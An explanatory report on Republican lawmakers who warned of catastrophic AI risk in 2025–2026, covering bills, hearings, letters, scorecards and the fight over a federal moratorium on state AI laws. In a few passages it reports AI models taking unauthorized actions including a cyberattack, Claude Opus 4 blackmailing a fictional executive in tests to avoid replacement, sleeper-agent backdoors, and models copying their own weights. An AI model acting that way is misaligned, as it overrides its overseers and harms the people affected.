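# Republican lawmakers who pressed catastrophic AI risk in Congress after 2024

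## Background: AI risk, Congress and the Republican Party after 2024

In 2025 and 2026 a small number of Republicans in Congress warned that advanced artificial intelligence could kill huge numbers of people or escape human control, and that the companies building it were accountable to nobody. They wrote bills on these issues, mostly with Democrats. Meanwhile, President Donald Trump and most Republican leaders in Congress opposed new rules for AI companies.

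### Terms

*Catastrophic AI risk* is the chance that an AI system causes or enables harm on a very large scale, either because someone misuses it or because it acts outside human control. For example, a terrorist group might misuse a chatbot to get expert help in making a pathogen.

*Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Mild, temporary versions have already happened. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that models under internal testing at Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading AI developers, took unauthorized actions, including a cyberattack on the infrastructure of another AI company, Hugging Face. Both developers then took steps to pause training while they investigated, so people were still in control. People fear a system that could prevent such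 a pause, and they worry mostly about *AI agents*, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on computers with little human direction.

*Superintelligence* means an AI system that exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, from biology to military strategy, though bills word the definition differently. A program that beats every living chess player does not qualify, because it excels at only one task.

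A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models of its time; OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was one in September 2026. Capability is hard to write into a statute, so lawmakers often use the amount of computation used to train a model as a stand-in.

### How a bill moves or stalls

The member who introduces a bill is its sponsor, and other members usually sign on as cosponsors to show support. The bill then goes to a committee. Senate AI bills often go to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, which Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, chaired in 2026. The chair largely decides whether the committee takes up a bill, and most bills never leave committee.

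A bill that leaves committee still needs time on the floor, and the majority party's leaders control the schedule. In 2025 and 2026 those leaders were Speaker Mike Johnson in the House and Majority Leader John Thune in the Senate. A simple majority can pass a bill in the House, but ending debate on most bills in the Senate takes 60 of the 100 votes. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) gives this threshold as the reason AI bills need support from both parties. Republicans held the Senate by 53 to 47 (NPR, *Democrats win full control of Congress*, 2026), so even a united party needed seven votes from the other side.

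Any senator may try to pass a bill quickly by asking for unanimous consent. If nobody objects, the bill passes without a recorded vote, but a single objection ends the attempt. Senators sometimes ask even when they expect to fail, because an opponent then has to object in public.

Both chambers must pass the same text for a bill to become law. If the president vetoes it, a two-thirds vote in each chamber can override the veto. A Congress lasts two years, and bills unfinished at the end must be reintroduced in the next one. The weeks between a November election and the new Congress in January are called the *lame-duck session*, when members who have lost or are retiring still vote. Leaders use it to pass what they can before the deadline, often by adding smaller measures to bills that have to pass, such as the annual defense bill.

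### How AI safety became a Democratic cause

Concern about catastrophic AI risk was nonpartisan at first. An executive order, which a president can issue without Congress, did much to associate it with one party. President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives presidents powers over private industry, to require developers of very large models to tell the government about their training runs and share their safety test results. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros).

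Biden's executive order on AI covered much more than extreme risks. It also addressed discrimination by algorithms and the treatment of workers, so Republicans who cared little about training runs could still object to much of it. In its July 2024 platform, the party promised to repeal the order, calling it dangerous and accusing Biden of imposing left-wing ideas on the technology. Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. After that, Republicans who wanted the government to see safety tests of frontier models were asking for something close to what their party had just campaigned to abolish.

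### Romney's bill on extreme risks

The label had never fitted very well, because a stricter scheme than Biden's came from a Republican. On April 16, 2024 Senator Mitt Romney of Utah published a framework with Jack Reed, a Rhode Island Democrat, Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican, and Angus King, a Maine independent who sits with the Democrats. They presented it, in Senator Angus King's office's *King, Colleagues Unveil Bipartisan Framework to Identify, Minimize Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2024), as the first from Congress to deal only with the extreme risks of advanced AI. (Jerry Moran is a different person from Nathaniel Moran, the Texas representative who later worked on emergency shutdown.)

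Romney spoke of "enormous risks to national security and our humanity at large" in the statement that accompanied the four senators' framework, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, published by Senator Jack Reed's office. The framework was narrower than his language suggests. It covered only biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats, and focused on the misuse of AI by foreign adversaries, terrorists and other bad actors.

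On December 19, 2024, Romney turned the framework into a bill, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024). The other three and Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, cosponsored it. The bill would have set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Department of Commerce, with authority over models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold Biden had used. To be covered, a model would also have had to be available to users in the United States and be either general-purpose or designed for sensitive fields such as biology or cyber operations.

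Before releasing such a model, the developer would have had to run an evaluation that the Office designed. The results would be compared with how far a person could get toward a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threat without the model's help. The developer would submit the results, and the head of the Office could then open a review of up to 90 days and forbid the release if the safeguards were inadequate. A developer whose release was forbidden could request a second review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Anyone who knowingly released a forbidden model would have faced up to ten years in prison, and lesser violations would have carried fines of up to $1 million a day.

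Despite its severity, the bill covered a narrow range of dangers. The Office could require tests only for those five kinds of threat, so it could not make a developer check whether a model would deceive its makers or resist being switched off. Loss of control could be covered, at most, in a study of unforeseen risks every two years. The Office could forbid only release outside the developer's custody, so it could not have halted the kind of internal testing in which the Anthropic and OpenAI models later misbehaved, although developers would have had to follow standards on cyber risk during training too.

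Romney had announced in 2023 that he would not run for re-election in 2024, and he introduced the bill about two weeks before that Congress ended. FYI's *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act*, a tracking page from the American Institute of Physics, lists no action after the introduction. The bill died on January 3, 2025, the day Romney left office. He probably meant to leave a text for others to take up, not to pass a law that month, having said that the framework might "serve as a starting point for discussion". Romney's sponsorship made the bill a weak precedent for Republicans, because he was the only Republican senator to vote to convict Trump at both impeachment trials.

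### The warnings of September 2026

For most of the next two years, lawmakers who worried about an AI catastrophe relied on outside experts and hypotheticals. In September 2026, people inside the AI companies began voicing similar worries publicly and more bluntly.

Jacob Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On September 8 (accounts differ by a day) he announced his resignation from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Researchers had quit with similar warnings before, but this time, as Nolan pointed out, colleagues who had not quit agreed with him. VandeHei and Allen (2026) collected their posts in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend), put the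 chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more concerned.

Hours before Coxon's post, OpenAI's research vice-president, Aidan Clark, had wondered publicly for the first time whether things were moving too fast, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026). In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had already signed a letter asking for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. They were worried about AI that improves AI. Once a model can do that, VandeHei and Allen explain, progress accelerates and the results become much harder to predict or control.

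Hubinger's figure is a personal judgment that nobody can check. VandeHei and Allen think it reckless to ignore the warnings but concede that the warnings are impossible to validate. Critics suspect the companies of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations and attract rules that would suit the biggest firms. That suspicion is more plausible for a chief executive preparing a stock-market listing than for a researcher who resigns, or one who says his own employer has no plan. Hubinger's figure is also not unusual in the field. Nolan cites a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad, and 10 percent when asked specifically about losing control.

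Solender reported that within a week the warnings had revived several bipartisan bills in Congress. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found that more lawmakers were willing to regulate AI but had no quick way to do it. The House was about to leave for a six-week recess, and according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), neither party was united behind a plan and no bill had a critical mass of support.

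### The midterms and the next Congress

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, 2026. The next morning, Mesa (2026) reported in *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* an Associated Press estimate giving them about 255 of the 435 House seats. Their Senate total reached 56 on November 17, when the Associated Press called Alaska for Mary Peltola. Hanson (2026) noted in *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip* that this total includes two senators who caucus with the Democrats but do not belong to the party.

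From January 2027, Democrats will control the House and the Senate, chair the committees and decide which bills reach the floor. Hakeem Jeffries of New York is in line to be Speaker. Democrats will still be four votes short of 60 in the Senate. Trump keeps the veto and said before the election, "I'll become Mr. Veto." If every member votes, overriding a veto would take 67 senators, 11 more than the Democrats have, and 290 representatives, about 35 more than they have. Republicans who already favor rules for AI will lose any chairmanships they hold, but they are the most likely source of the votes Democrats lack.

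### Timeline

- October 30, 2023: Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- April 16, 2024: Romney and three other senators publish their framework on extreme AI risks.
- December 19, 2024: Romney introduces the bill based on it, which dies two weeks later.
- January 20, 2025: Trump returns to office and revokes Biden's order.
- July 1, 2025: The Senate strips from a budget bill the state-law moratorium, a proposal to bar states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years.
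- September 2025: Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduce a bill for federal testing of advanced AI.
- June 2026: Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulate a draft on frontier models. It includes three years of preemption, meaning that federal law would override state laws on the subject, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
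- September 8, 2026: Coxon resigns from Anthropic.
- Mid-September 2026: Some House Democrats ask Johnson to delay the recess until Congress passes AI safeguards, as reported in CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*.
- November 3, 2026: Democrats win the House and the Senate.
- November 4, 2026: Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, calls for a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*.
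- Early December 2026: The lame-duck session is under way, with Republicans still in charge of both chambers until the new Congress meets in January.

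## Which Republicans warned of catastrophe, and what counts as a warning

By September 2026, members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the AI industry or help it grow, as Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. Many Republicans had complained about AI by then, but only some of them worried that it might kill large numbers of people or escape human control, while others worried about electricity bills.

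### Four separate worries

Lawmakers often run several dangers of AI together. At least four are worth separating:

- Loss of control: fear of superintelligence belongs here if the member is afraid of what the system itself might do.
- Catastrophic misuse: biological or chemical weapons made with AI's help, or very destructive cyberattacks.
- The unchecked power of AI companies: a few firms make decisions that affect everybody, and nobody can hold them to account.
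- Everyday harms: chatbots that encourage teenagers to hurt themselves, lost jobs, higher power bills.

Loss of control and catastrophic misuse both count as catastrophic risk, but they call for different remedies. An AI system that obeyed every order would pose no danger of loss of control, but a terrorist could still use it to cause a catastrophe. A warning about AI and hacking counts only if the member means something much bigger than ordinary crime like credit card theft, such as an attack that shuts down hospitals and power grids across the country.

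Concerns about company power are harder to classify. A member who warns that a company could use a superintelligence to take over a government is warning of catastrophic misuse, but complaints that technology firms are too rich or silence conservatives don't count.

Warnings about everyday harms do not count, even when those harms affect millions of people. Job loss is the hardest case to classify, because mass unemployment would be an enormous harm. But an AI system that replaces an office worker is doing what its owner wants, and usually something legal, so it is neither misused nor out of control.

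How a member raised the danger also matters. Writing a bill about loss of control takes staff time and carries some political risk. Asking a question at a hearing involves almost none of either, and signing a letter with dozens of colleagues involves little more.

### The China committee hearing of June 2025

Some of the clearest early evidence comes from a hearing on AI held on June 25, 2025, by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, usually called the China committee. Most of the discussion was about beating China, and the chairman, Michigan Republican John Moolenaar, compared AI to the space race. But two of the three witnesses also raised the risk of losing control of AI in their opening statements, according to the committee's transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025).

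One was Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who runs government affairs at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. Beall told the committee that the United States was in two races with China. The first was for commercial dominance, a traditional great-power contest for economic, military and geopolitical advantage, with AI as a new tool. He called the second, the race to superintelligence, "humanity against time" because people might lose control of such a system. He asked Congress for a classified program to measure the risks of loss of control and of weaponization. He also suggested narrow talks with China if uncontrollable systems seemed close.

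Beall's written testimony, which the U.S. House of Representatives published, was blunter. He wrote that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived" and that the two countries might need a treaty. He left both points out of his spoken statement.

The other was Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, who expected very powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027. Clark described an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude Opus 4 act as an assistant at a fictional company. Emails implied that the company would soon replace the model, and that the executive in charge of replacing it was having an affair. In some runs the model tried to blackmail the executive to avoid being replaced. Clark said that models from every major developer behaved similarly in tests, but that nobody had yet seen it happen in the real world.

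Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked Clark about this experiment. Dunn found it disturbing that "my computer could turn on me" and asked whether he should be worried. Clark said no, because AI companies do this kind of research and publish it. That is weak reassurance, because publishing the result tells people that a model will blackmail someone but does not stop it. Dunn then asked whether a Chinese model could behave normally for six months and then change. Clark said Anthropic's researchers had shown that someone could build such a "sleeper agent" into a model, and that one of the company's teams would need about a month to test a single model for it. Dunn replied, "I am not sure I feel a lot better." But a minute later, the third witness, defense analyst Thomas Mahnken, named overregulation as a mistake Congress might make, and Dunn said he was concerned about that too.

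Nathaniel Moran of Texas went furthest of the Republicans. He explained that a modern AI system in effect writes its own rules, rather than having programmers write them one by one. As he understood it, AI would soon do its own research and development, and solve problems "in ways sometimes that we can't control". He asked how the United States could use this while keeping it from China, and what red line America could not let the Chinese cross.

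Clark answered that "you wouldn't want an AI system that very occasionally tries to blackmail you" to design its successor. Beall put the red line at the point where an AI system could build its own successors. This was a different kind of red line from the one Moran had asked about, since an American system could cross it as easily as a Chinese one. Moran said he absolutely agreed, and then said that America had to win the race, but he did not say what it should do if it reached the line first.

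Seven Republicans asked questions that morning, and only Dunn and Moran asked about AI acting outside human control. Dusty Johnson of South Dakota said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of" many members, but he was mostly afraid of losing to China. He asked whether too much attention to safety would slow America down. Clark thought it would not, and Mahnken said "Absolutely." Ashley Hinson of Iowa asked Clark about conflicts of interest, pointing to Anthropic staff with ties to the Biden administration and to Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded much AI safety work. Jill Tokuda of Hawaii, a Democrat, asked the most direct question about loss of control. She wanted to know whether any country's loss of control, including America's, could produce an independent AI that the whole world would have to contend with, but her time ran out before anyone could answer.

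### The Oversight roundtable of April 2026

On April 16, 2026, a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee held a roundtable on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". Anthropic had just announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at breaking into software that the company limited its use to selected customers. Several members were visibly anxious about the model, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an account from Representative Min's office.

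The account covers four Republicans, whose concerns had little in common. Eli Crane of Arizona asked the panel whether, in the AI race, "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". William Timmons of South Carolina asked whether it should be illegal for AI to make pornographic images of real people. Eric Burlison of Missouri compared one company's automated factories to Star Trek and asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms. John McGuire of Virginia worried that an AI model might stop the American military from using lethal force because it had reached its own moral conclusion.

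McGuire was worried about control, since he described a machine that would not follow orders. But he feared a weapon that fails to fire, which is a military problem and probably not a catastrophe. Of the four, only Crane's question is clearly about catastrophe, and Crane did not say how the destruction would happen. Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, told the lawmakers that he did not think AI would kill them, though he wanted the government to fund safety research seriously.

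### The letters of May 13, 2026

Four weeks later, 35 House members wrote to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity. Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, and Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, led the effort. The letter, published by Latta's office (2026), is about what Mythos could do. According to Anthropic, the model had found thousands of serious flaws, unknown to the software's makers, in every major operating system and web browser. By April 7, more than 99 percent of the flaws still had no fix.

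The members asked Cairncross for a plan to handle a flood of newly discovered flaws, and for a voluntary system that would give trusted defenders early access to such models. They also wanted agencies to watch for sudden jumps in models' abilities in cyberattacks, AI research, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear work. They asked for plans in case someone stole a model or a developer released a similar one without safeguards.

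Nineteen of the letter's signers are Republicans and 16 are Democrats, though the letter does not list their parties. The Republicans, who make up less than a tenth of their party's House members, are Latta, Jay Obernolte, Nathaniel Moran, Moolenaar, Gus Bilirakis, Vince Fong, Nicholas Begich, Mariannette Miller-Meeks, James Baird, Michael Rulli, Pat Harrigan, Buddy Carter, Randy Weber, Erin Houchin, Mike Haridopolos, Troy Balderson, Russell Fry, Julie Fedorchak and Gary Palmer.

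Their letter counts as a warning of catastrophic misuse. It does not mention loss of control or superintelligence. The closest it comes is a discussion of AI that helps develop its successors, but its concern there is that thieves would have more to steal and the government would have less time to react. In *Latta, Matsui, and 33 Members Send Letter to National Cyber Director*, from his office, Representative Latta named the danger as "China and other bad actors".

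Signing the letter also did not commit anyone to new rules for AI companies. The following month Fong, one of the 19, said that more regulation now would "stifle innovation", according to *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*, an article by the Washington news outlet NOTUS. His view is compatible with the letter, because the signers asked the government to prepare and left the companies mostly free.

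On the same day, Senator Jim Banks of Indiana went considerably further in his own letter to five senior officials. According to his office's *Senator Banks calls for strong AI oversight* (2026), Banks wrote that there were "unresolved questions" about whether people can keep powerful AI systems under control, especially as companies pursue superintelligence. He asked when the government should require companies to report incidents, such as an AI system trying to copy its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of the company's computers. He also asked what would happen if a company refused to share safety information, since the existing agreements were voluntary.

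Banks has the same difficulty as Moran. He thinks the most important threshold may be AI that outperforms humans at developing better AI, and he wants America to get there before China. Beall had told the House that danger starts at that point. Banks accepts that there is a danger and calls winning the race while managing the risks a "dual mandate", but he does not say which should take priority if they conflict.

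### The members compared

The table applies the test to the Republicans who come up most often in this debate, and to some less famous ones.

| Member | Statement or action | Main concern | Related bill | Warning of catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sen. Josh Hawley (Missouri) | September 29, 2025: introduced a bill for federal testing of advanced AI. June 9, 2026: published "AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It" | Loss of control, company power and everyday harms | Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill | Yes, mainly because of the bill |
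| Rep. Nathaniel Moran (Texas) | June 25, 2025: said AI would soon do its own research, sometimes in ways people can't control | Loss of control; China | Shutdown bill with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat | Yes |
| Sen. Jim Banks (Indiana) | May 13, 2026: doubted that people can keep powerful AI under control | Loss of control; misuse; China | – | Yes |
| Sen. John Kennedy (Louisiana) | Sponsored a bill on emergency shutdown | Loss of control | Kennedy shutdown bill | Yes, because of the bill |
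| Sen. Mike Rounds (South Dakota) | Quoted in January 2026: "Bad guys" could use AI to create pandemics | Misuse | – | Yes |
| Rep. Bob Latta (Ohio) | May 13, 2026: led the letter on software flaws found by AI | Misuse | – | Yes |
| Rep. Jay Obernolte (California) | May 13, 2026: signed the same letter | Misuse | Draft on frontier models with Lori Trahan | Yes, for misuse |
| Rep. Neal Dunn (Florida) | June 25, 2025: asked about blackmail and sleeper agents | Loss of control | – | Yes, but only in questions |
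| Rep. Eli Crane (Arizona) | April 16, 2026: asked if the AI race might end in "our own destruction" | Unspecified destruction | – | Yes, but only in a question |
| Rep. Marjorie Taylor Greene (Georgia, until January 2026) | June 3, 2025: said nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years | Unknown future abilities; the powers of states | – | Loosely |
| Sen. Marsha Blackburn (Tennessee) | June 30, 2025: said a compromise on the state-law moratorium could let technology companies exploit children | Everyday harms; company power | Probably a cosponsor of Hawley–Blumenthal | Borderline |
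| Sen. Ted Budd (North Carolina) | June 26, 2026: wrote to the White House about reports that it had stopped publication of AI test results | Testing of frontier models | – | Unclear |
| Rep. Dusty Johnson (South Dakota) | June 25, 2025: said anyone who felt no urgency was not paying attention | Losing to China | – | No |
| Sen. Thom Tillis (North Carolina) | July 1, 2025: cast the only vote to keep the state-law moratorium | – | – | The vote gives no evidence either way |
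| Sen. Jon Husted (Ohio) | Before the 2026 midterms: sponsored a bill on the cost of power for data centers | Everyday harms | Ratepayer Protection Act | No |

### Hard cases

Hawley is the most prominent Republican in the table, and for most of 2026 he talked mainly about everyday harms. Axios' *Inside Josh Hawley's anti-AI strategy* (2026) described him in January as betting that children's safety, fear for jobs and rising costs could turn his party against technology companies. His June op-ed in The Free Press, *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It* (2026), has a title that sounds like a warning about loss of control, but it opens with a crowded town meeting in Festus, Missouri, and his office summarized its subjects as jobs, data centers and safety. He would be a doubtful case based on the op-ed alone.

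Senator Hawley's testing bill is enough to count him among the Republicans who warned of catastrophe. It would require the Secretary of Energy to send Congress a plan that includes evaluations of existential risk, according to Legisletter's bill-tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Hawley did little to publicize this requirement. When he introduced the bill, his office's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025) described its purpose as protecting national security, civil liberties and labor. Perhaps he takes catastrophe seriously but thinks voters care more about other things. Or Blumenthal, his Democratic co-author, may care more about the existential risk evaluations than he does.

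The case for including Blackburn rests mainly on her apparent cosponsorship of the same bill, since her best-known objections to AI companies are about children and musicians. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) lists only Hawley and Blumenthal at its introduction. Legisletter later showed one Republican cosponsor, from Tennessee and on the Commerce Committee, which fits Blackburn.

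A senator's attacks on data centers are not evidence that the senator fears superintelligence if the senator never mentions control. Halting construction would arguably do more about superintelligence than Banks's letter, because companies train frontier models in data centers. That is a strong argument about which policies reduce the risk, but it doesn't show what the senator is afraid of. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) describes Hawley and Blumenthal's GRID Act as making data centers supply their own power so that households do not pay for it. A company could comply by building a power plant next to its data center, and could still train any model it wanted.

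Husted's Ratepayer Protection Act, an even simpler case, would have kept consumers and small businesses from paying for the grid upgrades that data centers need, but it failed to pass. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only AI legislation Congress could plausibly pass before the midterms was a fairly weak measure on electricity costs, despite that month's warnings of human extinction.

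Some Republicans take superintelligence very seriously and still do not warn about it. For *What Washington Says About AGI*, Roe (2026) used one AI model to research every member's public statements and another to score them. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches humans at most mental work. Roe scored belief in AGI separately from fear of it, and listed about 20 members who took the idea seriously, ten of them Republicans. Roe described only two of the ten, Hawley and Nathaniel Moran, as clearly concerned about safety, and Rounds as somewhat concerned. Most of the rest were afraid that China would get there first, which is a reason to speed up. Nancy Mace of South Carolina said that if America fell behind, "all other risks will seem tame by comparison".

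Bruce Westerman, an Arkansas Republican on Roe's list, said that humankind might have been better off without discovering AI, but that "the cat's out of the bag" and it was now a race. This is closer to a warning than anything Mace said, but Westerman did not ask anyone to act on it.

Senator Budd may be warning of catastrophe, or he may just favor transparency. The letter from his office (2026) concerns reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government office that tests frontier models, had been told to stop publishing its findings. People worried about misuse or loss of control need those findings, but so does a company deciding which model to buy.

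### Newsweek's scorecard and other counts

Newsweek's AI Policy Scorecard, published in September 2026, rates 537 members of Congress based on their votes, sponsored bills and public statements (*Newsweek Maps Congress on AI as Putin Aide Warns on Trade*, 2026). Scores run from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster). Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) lists five categories: safety, jobs and the economy, regulation, national security, and data centers. The parties' averages were close in every category except data centers, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97.

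A low score does not show that a member fears a catastrophe, because the scale measures enthusiasm for AI and safety is only one of the five categories. A member who opposes data centers for their noise and wants to protect call-center jobs could score close to 1 without ever having thought about superintelligence.

A high score doesn't show that a member is unconcerned about catastrophic risk, either. Newsweek rated Miller-Meeks a booster, but she signed the May letter. At the June 2025 hearing, Moran called it "an absolute" that the country needed more power for AI facilities, a view that should raise his score. Minutes later, he brought up AI that people can't control. The scorecard doesn't even reliably identify members who worry about electricity bills, since Husted, who worried about them, was also rated a booster. Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost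 their seats by the next day were boosters, but this is evidence about the politics of data centers and has very little to do with catastrophic risk.

NOTUS ran a similar survey in June 2026, with the same limitation. It classified 256 members as positive, critical or mixed on AI, and found nearly 70 percent of the Republicans positive and fewer than 15 percent critical. The reporter emailed every member to check the result and moved about a dozen Democrats out of the critical group after their staff objected. Only one Republican office asked for a change, saying its boss was very positive rather than mixed.

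*Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (Amram 2026) grades members on a more useful question, whether they have taken catastrophic risk seriously in public. By that standard, 42 senators in the next Congress and 120 House members earn an A or a B, far more than the 20 or so on Roe's list in January. The counts differ partly because Roe was looking for belief in AGI, and probably also because of the wave of warnings in September. The AI model Claude did the first round of grading. Amram then checked nearly every senator but had not checked the House as thoroughly, so the Senate count is more reliable.

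## Who may regulate AI: Greene, the fight over state laws and the Frontier Act

Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia warned of an AI catastrophe only in a loose sense, but she made the best-known Republican case for letting states regulate AI. She made it on June 3, 2025, twelve days after voting for a bill that would have blocked states from regulating AI.

### The ten-year moratorium

Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee put the state-law moratorium into that year's budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill. The moratorium would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law regulating AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems". The last term included software whose scores or recommendations substantially influence a human decision, so it probably covered programs that rank job applicants.

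States could still have passed AI laws, but they could not have enforced most of them, new or existing, until 2035. The clause made exceptions for laws that helped companies deploy AI, laws that carried criminal penalties, and general laws that treated AI like anything else. A state could have prosecuted someone who used a chatbot to commit fraud, but it could not have fined the chatbot's developer for failing to test it for dangerous abilities. The moratorium would have replaced state AI laws with "essentially nothing", according to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group.

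Republicans used a budget bill because a procedure called *reconciliation* lets the Senate pass certain tax and spending measures by a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. The House passed the bill 215 to 214 early on May 22, 2025. If Greene had voted no, it would have failed by one vote, although the leaders might have found another yes vote among the two Republicans who missed the vote and the one who voted "present".

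### Greene's argument

Greene wrote on X that she had not known about the clause, which was on pages 278 and 279 of the bill. She said she was "adamantly OPPOSED" to it and "would have voted NO if I had known this was in there." She promised to vote against the bill if it came back from the Senate with the clause still in it. The committee had published the clause more than a week before the House vote, and Democrats had attacked it in the committee's debate. It was easy to miss in a bill of more than a thousand pages, but several Democrats told her that checking the text was part of her job.

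She gave two reasons. One was that the clause violated the rights of states. The other was about AI itself: "We have no idea what AI will be capable of" in ten years, she wrote, so tying the states' hands was "potentially dangerous". Spelled out, the argument about AI goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody knows what AI will be able to do in ten years.
2. If it turns out to be dangerous, some government has to be able to respond, and only the states are doing anything.
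3. So Congress should not disarm the states for ten years.

Greene's argument depends on the states being the only ones acting, though she did not say so. A ban on state laws would do much less harm if a federal regulator were ready to step in.

Her claim about uncertainty has held up well. Less than a year after the House vote, when the moratorium would have had about nine years left, Anthropic announced Mythos, the model that found serious flaws in every major operating system. States don't know enough to write good rules either, but their mistakes are easier to fix because a state legislature can repeal a bad law the next year, while undoing the moratorium would have taken another act of Congress.

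Greene's claim about states grew stronger after she wrote. In June 2025 no state had a law in force on catastrophic risk from frontier models, and California's governor had vetoed such a bill the year before. State AI laws dealt with matters like deepfakes, hiring and the imitation of musicians' voices. California then enacted a frontier safety law, SB 53, in September 2025, and New York followed in December with the RAISE Act. Illinois had passed a bill by June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The moratorium would have made laws like these largely useless.

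Even so, state laws are poorly suited to preventing a catastrophe. Georgia can do little about a model that a California company trains in Texas, but a pathogen designed with that model's help would still reach Georgia. California has more power to act because several of the leading developers have their headquarters there. On catastrophic risk, then, Greene, a Georgia Republican, was mostly defending California's power to regulate.

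### Objections to leaving it to the states

Supporters of the moratorium warned of fifty conflicting rulebooks, but two laws conflict only if a company cannot obey both. If California and New York each require a developer to publish a safety framework, the result is extra paperwork, which OpenAI can handle. The objection is much stronger for a startup that sells hiring software in thirty states. A related objection is that developers do not want to build a separate model for each state, so the strictest big state may end up setting the rules for people in other states, who cannot vote there.

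They also pointed out that AI is interstate commerce, which the Constitution lets Congress regulate. Congress overrides state laws fairly often, so Greene's claim about states' rights is legally doubtful. But she had a decent legal argument she did not use. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that barred states from authorizing sports betting, because it gave orders to state governments rather than regulating private parties. The moratorium used similar wording. Its defenders could have replied that it gave companies a right to operate free of state AI rules, and that the Court has accepted the airline deregulation law, which gave airlines a similar right. I am not sure how a court would have ruled.

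Some also argued that state laws would slow America down in its competition with China. Federal rules could do the same, so this argument is about how much to regulate and has little bearing on who should write the rules.

### Catastrophe or federalism?

Greene did have catastrophe partly in mind. In another post about the clause, she said she would not vote for the development of Skynet, the AI that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films. But even in that post, her complaint was that Congress would be destroying federalism.

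Greene was probably defending federalism first, and the dangers of AI gave her an unusually good example of why it matters. Someone mainly afraid of catastrophe should welcome a strong federal safety law, since it would cover every developer in the country. But Greene wrote in June that Congress should be "reducing federal power and preserving state power". In November 2025, when Republican leaders tried again, she wrote that states must keep the right to make laws on AI "and anything else". Her argument about uncertainty can still be right, whatever her motive was.

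### The Senate removes the moratorium

Under the Senate's reconciliation rules, the clause had to affect the federal budget. Ted Cruz, the Commerce Committee's chairman, therefore turned the ban into a funding condition. States that enforced AI laws would have lost access to certain federal broadband funds.

Josh Hawley had said in May that he would try to get the moratorium out of the bill. Like Greene, he appealed to federalism and said states should be able to try different approaches. He was also angrier at the companies than she was. Later that year, he said in Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* that under the current rules "the corporations do whatever they want".

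Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had more influence on the outcome. Her state had passed a law in 2024 to stop AI from imitating musicians' voices without permission, and the moratorium threatened it. On June 29 she and Cruz agreed on a compromise that cut the moratorium from ten years to five and exempted state laws on children's online safety and on people's names, voices and likenesses. But an exempted law still could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Almost any law that forces a company to change its product is a burden, so companies could have challenged the laws the compromise was meant to save.

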